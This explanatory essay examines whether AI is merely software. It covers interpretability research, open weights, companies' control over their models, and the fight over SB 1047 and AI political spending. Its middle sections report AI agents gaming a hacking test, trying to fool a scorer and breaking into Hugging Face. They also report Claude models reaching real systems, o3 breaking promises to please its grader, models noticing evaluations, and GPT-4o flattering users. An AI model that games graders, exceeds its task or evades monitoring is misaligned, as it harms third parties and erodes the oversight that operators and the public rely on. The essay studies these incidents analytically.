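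Casado conceded, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" what he signed, and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". The claim was still pinned to the top of Casado's Twitter page several months after he retracted it, and a16z didn't answer Lovely's request for comment. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody involved has written to either government to correct the statement.

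Lovely's article calls the statement a lie. Carmack's excuse suggests he was careless, and there is no direct evidence of what the others believed when they signed. Casado is harder to excuse because he has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford and made the claim to the Senate under his own name.

British legislators don't seem to have believed it. The House of Lords committee report *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) cites a16z's evidence about the danger of monopoly, but it still lists the difficulty of interpreting "black-box processes" among the problems with language models, citing evidence from Google and Microsoft, among others. In January 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long survey of unsolved problems in the field.

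### What can researchers see inside a model?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They mostly study activations, the numbers a model calculates while it handles an input. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one input to the next.

The first successes were with models that recognise pictures. Chris Olah and others found single neurons that responded to wheels or to cars. They could even see that the car neuron used input from the wheel neurons to detect wheels underneath. But when Olah, Amodei and their colleagues at Anthropic turned to language models in 2021, most of the neurons they examined each responded to several unrelated things.

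They concluded that the model stored more concepts than it had neurons by representing each one as a pattern across many neurons. Researchers call this superposition. A television does something similar with colour. Each dot on the screen has only a red, a green and a blue light, which mix to make all the other colours. Someone who watched only the red lights would find them on for tomatoes, lemons and lilac curtains, and might decide that they meant nothing.

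To separate the mixtures, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each set of activations as a combination of patterns from a very long list, and training penalises it for using more than a few at a time. Many of these patterns, called features, match ideas that people recognise. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

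Researchers can also test a feature's label by turning the feature up or down. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept bringing the bridge into unrelated conversations. Such a test is better evidence than a label alone because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

By 2025 researchers could follow some short chains of features, called circuits. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Dallas, which triggers one for Texas. That feature and the one for "capital" then lead to "Austin". They had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions.

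In late 2024, the research lab Transluce used similar methods to correct a mistake in a small open-weight model from Meta. Like many models at the time, it answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers looked at which neurons responded most strongly to the question. Some usually responded to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 when the numbers are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, the model answered correctly.

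Yudkowsky, who saw the demonstration, says he applauded, but he also points out that anybody could have fixed the same mistake in a five-line program without months of research. He and Soares contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers knew what every number in it meant because they had put each one there for a reason.

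Anthropic has also tested whether these tools help find problems nobody has pointed out. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong with it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But they knew there was something to find, an advantage a real inspector wouldn't have.

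### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in May 2026, describes a way to read a model's activations as ordinary English. Researchers ran a large amount of text through a version of Claude and collected its activations. They then trained two more models as a pair. The verbaliser describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the original activation from that description alone. The pair scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

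The method is a little like describing a face over the phone to a police artist. If the drawing matches the photograph, the description must have contained most of what mattered. The method's descriptions were poor at first and became more informative with training.

Anthropic's researchers used the method to look for things that Claude registers but doesn't mention. In one case, they gave it SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that for 26% of the problems, the descriptions showed Claude registering that it was being evaluated, compared with under 1% of real conversations with users.

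If the verbaliser had been inventing suspicions at random, it should have done so about as often in both settings, so the difference probably reflects something real. The comparison isn't perfect, because fixing a bug differs from an ordinary chat in many other ways. But a developer who read only Claude's answers could have missed this, and it affects how much a good score on the test is worth.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* also reports an auditing test in which AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that its developers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the new tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the data that had made the model misbehave.

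The descriptions can also be wrong. Training rewards the verbaliser for helping its partner rebuild the activation, which isn't quite the same as telling the truth. The person on the telephone could add a scar that isn't there without doing any harm, if the artist had learned to ignore it. Dubach notes that the descriptions contain some false statements and vary with the layer of the model that the researchers examine. He recommends checking any repeated theme by another method, as the researchers did with their main findings. He also worries that if developers started rewarding models for innocent-looking descriptions, the models would learn to satisfy the reader.

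Nanda favours a simpler tool, the probe, which he described to 80,000 Hours as "really boring" but effective. A probe is a small formula that detects one thing in the activations. To make one, researchers collect activations from, say, requests about weapons and requests about other subjects, and train the formula to separate them. A probe needs so little computation that it can run all the time, but it detects only what somebody thought to look for. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to prove that a model isn't deceptive, because too much of the model would remain unexplained and the unexplained part could contain the deception. He doubts that any other method can prove it either.

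Some researchers think models may be less complicated than they look. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire published a post about an old image-recognition model, Inception v1. He argues that one of its neurons, which responded to both cars and cats, was detecting a V shape that the two have in common. Researchers had long taken this neuron as a sign of hopeless complexity. If many other odd neurons can be explained this way, interpretability could advance much faster than Amodei's figures suggest.

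The post got an enthusiastic reception, but *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, also quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the post is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. It isn't clear what this percentage measures, so his figure is best taken as an expert's way of saying "very little". Cammarata's idea has the advantage that others can test it one neuron at a time.

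In 2025 Amodei bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become something like a reliable medical scan for AI. Anthropic also aimed to be able to detect most problems in its models by 2027. The 2026 work has brought this closer, but the descriptions these tools produce still need checking by other means, so the tools can't yet be used to show that a model is free of problems.

### Does publishing the weights help?

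Casado is partly right that open models are safer because people can look inside them. Outside users of a closed model can only send in text and get text back, so they can't study its activations. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can read every activation and change any weight. Transluce could find the Bible verses only because Meta had published its model. Anthropic has released versions of its new tool for popular open-weight models.

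People still compare AI to readable code. "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a 2026 letter with 25 signatures on a Microsoft website, begins with the success of open-source software, which anyone could read and modify, according to *The State of AI*. Anyone can modify open weights too, but they are harder to read. SCL's *Who's been regulating my AI?*, a legal commentary on the Lords' report, says that publishing a model's parameters "does not demystify" its decisions.

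At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked his audience which groups fully understand how modern AI works. The options included computer scientists, the staff of the big laboratories and Geoffrey Hinton. His answer was that nobody does, because AIs are black boxes. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026), a blogger who had spoken at the same event accepts that nobody fully understands AI but objects to the term "black box". He argues that anyone with the weights can look inside, but the science of explaining what they see is young. He compares this to the study of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s but still disagree about what parts of it do.

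This isn't very encouraging, though Henry means it to be, because biologists have had the full plan of the worm's 302 neurons for forty years and that hasn't been enough to understand the worm. Researchers do have better access to a model than biologists have to a worm, since they can record every activation exactly and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

People with complete access to a system can still misunderstand it if they lack the right ideas. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of brain research on a complete simulation of a 1970s chip that ran simple video games. They could record everything the chip did. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped *Donkey Kong* but not the other games. A brain researcher might have concluded that these transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*, but engineers who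 know the chip could reject that because each transistor does a small general job that any game might need. No engineer knows a language model that way, so nobody can check explanations of how it works against a design.

Understanding part of a model also doesn't guarantee control over it. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical study in which researchers could detect information about a hazard in a model's activations more often than the model acted on it in its answers, by 53 percentage points. It also cites tests in which engineers changed a model's behaviour more effectively by rewording the instructions or training it further than by adjusting features.

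Konrad and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't make explaining a model's inner workings the main condition for using it. Hospitals let a surgeon operate on the basis of examinations, supervised practice and records of results, without a theory of how her brain works, and they can stop her if things go wrong. Similar checks are sensible for many uses of AI, and people have usually relied on them when dealing with experts whose thinking they couldn't follow.

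Testing works less well if a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Konrad and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A surgeon also knows when she is sitting an exam, but her examiners have a lifetime's experience of how people behave after exams, and people who test models have no comparable experience with models.

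## Do owners control what their AI systems do?

A company might be able to control a model that it can't explain, just as a rider can control a horse without knowing its anatomy. Companies' legal control over their models is rarely in doubt, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether they can stop a model in time, and mostly discouraging on whether they can make it behave as they intend.

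### What ownership gives a company

Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI may change, sell or delete the models it makes. But owning its agents did nothing to restrain them when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Ownership mattered more afterwards, because it let the company decide how much outsiders could find out.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, and one from Redwood Research, which studies ways of controlling them. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. It also gave them free use of its models for the analysis and invited them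 back twice to fill gaps in the records. But they couldn't run the main model in the attack. OpenAI said that model was no longer available even to its own researchers.

The rights a company keeps after publishing a model's weights can be hard to enforce. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institution run by the People's Liberation Army, had built a military tool on an early version of Llama. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it couldn't take the model back.

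### Changing a model and switching it off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people. It praised plainly bad business ideas and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users, and few manufacturers could recall a product from so many customers so fast, so the reversal showed considerable operational control.

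The same episode counts against the idea that owners control how their AI systems behave, because OpenAI had not wanted its model to flatter users. OpenAI said it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the scores that guide training. It thought this had weakened the influence of the score that kept flattery in check, since people tend to approve of praise. Some testers had felt the new version was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it did well on the standard tests and users in a trial liked it.

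Withdrawing a model can be harder commercially than technically. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. It then kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026.

If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, it could still have released a less flattering version, but anyone who preferred the flattering one could have kept running it. Andreessen, who favours open release, could answer that it gives more people control. The users who lost GPT-4o in August wouldn't have needed OpenAI's permission to keep it. That advantage matters to anyone who worries about a few companies having too much power. But open release also lets people remove a model's safeguards, and the maker can't switch off their copies.

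Even with a closed model, an off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. On 4 July 2026, three days before the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents caused an outage in one of its internal systems. According to Wijk and colleagues, the company investigated, paused some tests, and moved to a fresh copy of the system, erasing messages agents had been leaving for one another. It restarted on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were exchanging messages again.

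The attack peaked on 11 July. Early the next day, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack, and the investigators never learned why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents had escaped OpenAI's control. She was right in this practical sense, although OpenAI still had the right to stop them.

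Anthropic has also been slow to notice trouble. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 records of Claude's work, found three of the cases but missed a fourth from January, which came to light in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. That result is fairly reassuring about how often Claude does this, but the search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records that looked most relevant.

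*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, mentions a longer lapse. Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, related to chemical and biological weapons. A company can have the right and the technical means to screen its models and still not know for most of a year that the screening has a gap.

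### What the agents did in July 2026

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data, and was supposed to work alone. In *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, one of the investigators says that an estimated 30 to 40% of the problems were impossible because the flaw wasn't serious enough to expose the data. The test's makers hadn't intended this. OpenAI had also trained the agents to keep trying when a task looked impossible.

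About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and in less than a week they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Within four hours they had found and verified a way to produce the right flag for any problem without solving it. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test included no such check.

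Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort. They mostly seem to have hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 had shown interest in the scorer. It was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' work. An AI model did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it closely.

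The agents' written reasoning gives some evidence of what they thought they were doing. Many noted that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email a real researcher to request data, and a fellow agent that had apparently done much to start the attack vetoed the idea as manipulative. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

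In some experiments, some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit LeCun's view that the agents only did what they were asked. Some recruited other agents for this, choosing ones that had little time left or had already spoiled their chances. OpenAI had given each agent its own problem, and one agent observed that nothing in its task told it to help anyone else. OpenAI had been training models to collaborate that spring, so the habit may well have come from that training. Even then, the company hadn't designed what the agents cooperated on.

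Three people spent six days at OpenAI studying records far too long to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack. The finer claims about motives therefore deserve some caution, though the break-in and the messages themselves are much less doubtful.

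### Working for the grade

A pupil who wants to learn and a pupil who only wants good marks may hand in the same homework, as long as the teacher marks it well. Telling them apart requires a case where learning and marks conflict. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried something similar with an AI model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers.

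The researchers used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that the company had saved at different stages of training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and staff memos. The documents for the first copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the second copy, they swapped these preferences. They put this information in training documents because a model that reads it in its instructions may infer that it is being tested.

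Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believing that the grader rewards finishing | Believing that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of o3 kept its promises mainly when it had learned that the grader liked honesty. In the other case it usually broke them, although OpenAI's leaders supposedly wanted it to keep them. Someone who saw only the 9% would have missed this and thought that training had made o3 more honest. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for choices that hardly matter, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, versions from later in training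 leaned further towards the grader's preference.

To check that their method could give a different answer, the researchers also trained one model to please users, another to please OpenAI's leaders and a third to please the grader. The method correctly identified which was which. On a model trained to cheat on tests, it measured an average shift towards the grader of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

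These results come from versions of o3 that had no safety training and that OpenAI never sold, so they don't show how often a finished product would behave this way. They also come from coding tasks, where the researchers expected the effect to be strongest. But they are evidence against Andreessen's remark that AI "has what we design into it". OpenAI designed the grader, but it didn't design the model to side with the grader against the company.

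Safety training may not fully solve the problem. Højmark and colleagues point out that if a model is trying to get a good grade, correcting it may only teach it what the grader rewards in that situation. It would then pass the next test too. The Hugging Face agents, which took great interest in an imaginary scorer, look like an extreme case of reward-seeking. Nobody has shown that they were seeking reward, because the investigation's terms excluded how their behaviour arose in training.

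### Safe because it is weak

A dog's owner might say it is safe because it is too small to hurt anyone, because it is obedient, or because it is on a lead. An AI company can give similar reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if misalignment did occur. The report rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the company's previous report.

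METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

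The review was fairly light, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's comments changed none of their conclusions. Their view is somewhat reassuring for now, but it is a poor basis for saying that people control AI. Companies are working hard to make their models more capable, and a model that doesn't obey becomes a bigger problem as its capabilities grow.

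### Neglect or misalignment?

People who agree about what happened in July disagree about what it shows. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the two main camps. Security practitioners mostly blame OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. Many people in AI safety see a failure of alignment, and expect such incidents to become more frequent and more damaging as agents grow more capable and learn to hide their reasoning.

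The security view has considerable merit. OpenAI was running agents that it had trained to persist, on a test that asked them to hack, and the system meant to contain them had security flaws. The four Claude cases also fit this view well. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had mistakenly connected the system to the real internet. A model that mistakes a real company for a mock-up and attacks it is not defying its makers.

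If the security practitioners are right, Andreessen's claim that AI is "owned by people" holds up, and people could control AI with methods they already have, but it isn't yet "controlled by people". Owners who fail to contain a system properly have only themselves to blame, but they can't say it is under control. They also need containment because engineers can't reliably give a model the aims they intended. If engineers could, gaps in containment would matter much less.

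The alignment researchers start from that last point. Better containment would have stopped the July attack, but the agents would still have been looking for a way to cheat. Their behaviour is also hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because so many of them noted that they were going beyond their task. The problem was not limited to OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model did things outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

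This evidence counts against owners having behavioural control, the kind of control Andreessen's argument most depends on. It doesn't bear on his point that AI is code with an owner, and it falls well short of showing that the agents wanted power or hated anyone. They mostly tried to deceive an automatic scorer, only rarely humans, and they left their reasoning where people could read it. The conditions were also unusual because so many of the tasks were impossible. But companies will keep giving agents impossible tasks, usually without knowing it.

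Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists who have argued since 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", take a position between the two camps. Their argument sounds like Andreessen's "computer program like any other", but they don't conclude from it that AI is already under control. They think companies should be liable for what their agents do, and they agree that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They still say prevention isn't a solved problem, because agents will keep improving and those methods will have to improve with them. They want more research on controlling agents, better tools based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools.

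They would put extra money into operational control before alignment. They are cautiously optimistic because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, which gives people time to respond. The argument is sensible, but it depends on future failures being as visible as this one, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are a reason to be less sure of that.

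Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing AI, as opposed to selling it. Andreessen's trust in testing, in the Stratechery interview, depends on a similar assumption. In July, the test itself harmed a company that had no part in it.

In their view, people own AI and should answer for it, and whether they control it depends on how much work they put into controlling it. The security practitioners could accept most of this. Alignment researchers would object that containment and monitoring, however thorough, won't be enough once agents are much more capable than the people watching them. The July investigation can't settle this because its terms excluded both how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how the agents came to behave as they did.

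## How is the claim used against regulation, and who gains from it?

People who say that AI is just software usually go on to say that governments should regulate how people use it and leave the models alone. Andreessen's firm, a16z, has made this case to the Senate, the White House and the California legislature. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AI is software, a neutral tool like a database.
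2. American software developers have never needed the government's permission to write or publish a program.
3. The worst things people might do with AI, such as making a biological weapon, are crimes already.
4. So governments should punish people who misuse AI, and put no special duties on the people who make models.

Andreessen argued for most of this in his June 2023 essay, where he said he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that wasn't already illegal. He also proposed that large AI companies should build as fast as they can but get no protection from competitors, that startups should be free to compete with them, and that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. He made much the same proposals to the Senate's AI Insight Forum that October, in the statement where he wrongly said the industry had solved the black-box problem.

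Andrew Ng made a similar argument to the forum. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he described AI as a large class of software that often uses mathematical equations to process data, and wrote that, like electricity, it has too many uses to list. In his newsletter the next year, he compared a model to an electric motor, which can go in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thought the law should deal with the bomb and leave the motor's maker alone. Midha (2024), then a partner at a16z, stated the bluntest conclusion on the firm's behalf in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*: "There should be zero liability at the model layer."

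### Is punishing misuse enough?

Regulating how AI is used often works well. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the laws against discrimination in lending still apply, and the officials who enforce them understand banking. A rule about the model itself would also affect people who use it for harmless tasks, such as writing poems.

Governments often regulate a product as well as its users. Midha compared making developers answer for misuse to holding carmakers liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. That would be unfair, but American carmakers have had to meet federal safety standards since the 1960s, even though drivers also need licences. Fitting good brakes at the factory is cheaper than asking every driver to test them. Similarly, a developer can test a model once before release, while most of its customers couldn't test it properly.

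Some software has needed permission, contrary to a16z's claim. For much of the 1990s, Americans needed a licence to export strong encryption, which the government classed as a munition. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote a popular encryption program, got round the rule by publishing his code as a book. The government largely abandoned the rule in 2000. The episode does support a16z's view that controls on software are hard to enforce.

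A more serious problem with the claim that existing law is enough is that criminal penalties deter only people who might commit the crime. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there was no malicious user to deter, because the company was running a test and the agents picked the target. Midha had said in 2024 that models were highly unlikely to go rogue and make weapons of mass destruction. Nothing so extreme has happened, but a policy aimed only at malicious users doesn't address break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

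Penalties also come too late to prevent some harms. Killing people with anthrax is a crime, but American laboratories must also register with the government before they can keep anthrax. Andreessen answers that AI is already everywhere and that people should use it for defence, for example to find security flaws before criminals do. That is good advice, but it is not a reason to exempt developers from testing their models.

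### Regulating mathematics

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). No known model had reached that threshold at the time. Andreessen later described a private meeting at which he told Biden's officials that they couldn't restrict AI because it was mathematics, which is taught everywhere. In his account, an official replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same with mathematics. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

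The order didn't restrict matrix multiplication or any other mathematics, and a student could still use the same formulas as OpenAI. It applied only to developers who ran those calculations on an enormous scale, which takes thousands of expensive chips for months. Governments treat heavy lorries differently from cars for a similar reason, since weight is easy to measure and gives a rough idea of how much damage a vehicle could do.

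Midha's objection to the threshold is better. He compared operations to the steel in a car, which is a poor guide to what the car can do, and pointed out that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. That is a good reason to expect a fixed threshold to go out of date. But his conclusion that it would soon cover many smaller developers doesn't follow, because a model that needed fewer operations would fall below the threshold.

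Midha's interviewer at a16z added that an Apple G4 computer from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under California's version of the rule. Midha called this a great example, but the interviewer had confused how fast a computer runs with how many operations a developer uses in total. A G4 could do about a billion calculations a second, so it would have needed about 3 billion years to reach the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

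### California's SB 1047

The biggest fight over this argument took place in California, where state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. After early amendments, the bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions of those models altered with at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations.

Developers of these models would have had to protect the weights from theft, write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor, and be able to shut the model down. The bill was about "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, or up to $10 million and $30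 million for a model whose computing cost $100 million.

A16z campaigned hard against the bill. Midha told founders to call their representatives and warned that no rational founder would risk "jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI. Wiener wrote to the firm on 1 July 2024 that its talk of criminal liability was misleading. The only crime involved was perjury, which a developer would commit by knowingly lying to the state about a model's risks. He also said that the $100 million threshold protected startups, that developers were already liable under existing law, and that they couldn't escape the bill by leaving California.

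In its 2 August reply, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) accepted that perjury requires a deliberate act, but its lawyers raised good objections. They argued that nobody can swear precisely to the size of a future risk, so frightened companies would list every danger they could think of and make the documents useless. They cited research on financial reports, which found that analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed too much. They also pointed out that auditors had no agreed standards for judging whether a model was safe.

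The firm's case that the bill would catch startups was weaker. It said startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that several had raised more than that from investors. A company that raises $150 million doesn't usually spend two-thirds of it training one model. The firm also said that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold applied to altering a model the bill already covered. These three were new models, for which the threshold was 10²⁶, and none of them had reached it.

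Andreessen Horowitz also made two arguments about existing law that are in tension. It called the bill unnecessary because laws against weapons and hacking already covered the risks, then argued later in the same letter that the bill would create new liability because existing law holds software developers responsible for rather little. Both can be true, since the first is about criminals and the second is about developers. But together they mean that existing law is enough only if one already believes developers shouldn't be liable.

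The firm also objected to the shutdown requirement, calling it an excessive burden. Andreessen writes in his essay that people control AI, and the bill required the richest developers to be able to turn it off. They didn't have to switch off copies outside their control, an exception Wiener added after open-source developers complained.

Later in August, Wiener dropped the perjury clause and a planned state agency, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. He also limited most penalties to cases where harm had happened or was imminent, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million altering a model. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z still opposed the bill, but the legislature passed it.

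Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although small, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a model was being used for something risky. His reasoning resembles a16z's case for regulating uses, but he also said that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and his concern about small models is a reason to regulate models more.

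A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who speak up. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The strictest duties in both laws fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the complaint about startups mostly doesn't apply to these laws. The campaign against SB 1047 stopped the audits and the shutdown requirement, but both states still regulated developers.

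### Little Tech and the elections of 2026

In July 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, Andreessen and Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda". They said bad government policy was the biggest threat to startups, which they called "Little Tech". They promised to support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who didn't.

They kept the promise in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. The network wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). By April 2026 the network and its affiliates said they had raised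 more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the company gave the money on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, but Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the super PACs. Both networks accept some rules, and they disagree most about whether Washington should override the states.

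They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, pointed out. So Leading the Future defeated the man but not the policy. These are some of the main races, using figures from Sataua and, for Colorado, from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

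| Race | Network | Candidate | Spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, primary | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th, primary | Public First | For Bores | about $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group | For Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st, House | Leading the Future | For Aaron Flint | $590,000 | Flint conceded |
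| Florida 25th, House | Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th, House | Public First | For Scott Singer | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Colorado 8th, House | Public First | Against Gabe Evans | $600,000 | Evans lost |

White's own figure for South Carolina is lower, at nearly $4.1 million. Graham's opponent used the support against her, calling her "Data Center Darline".

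Neither network did well in competitive races, and both mostly avoided them in the autumn. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Much of the rest of the autumn's money went to candidates in safe seats. Backing them makes a committee's success rate look better and may earn some gratitude, but it doesn't change who sits in Congress.

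Voters probably heard little of the argument about software. One of the network's committees spent about $372,000 on a Texas advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). He won his primary. The network's strategists would probably have used the claim that "AI is only software" if they had thought it would win votes.

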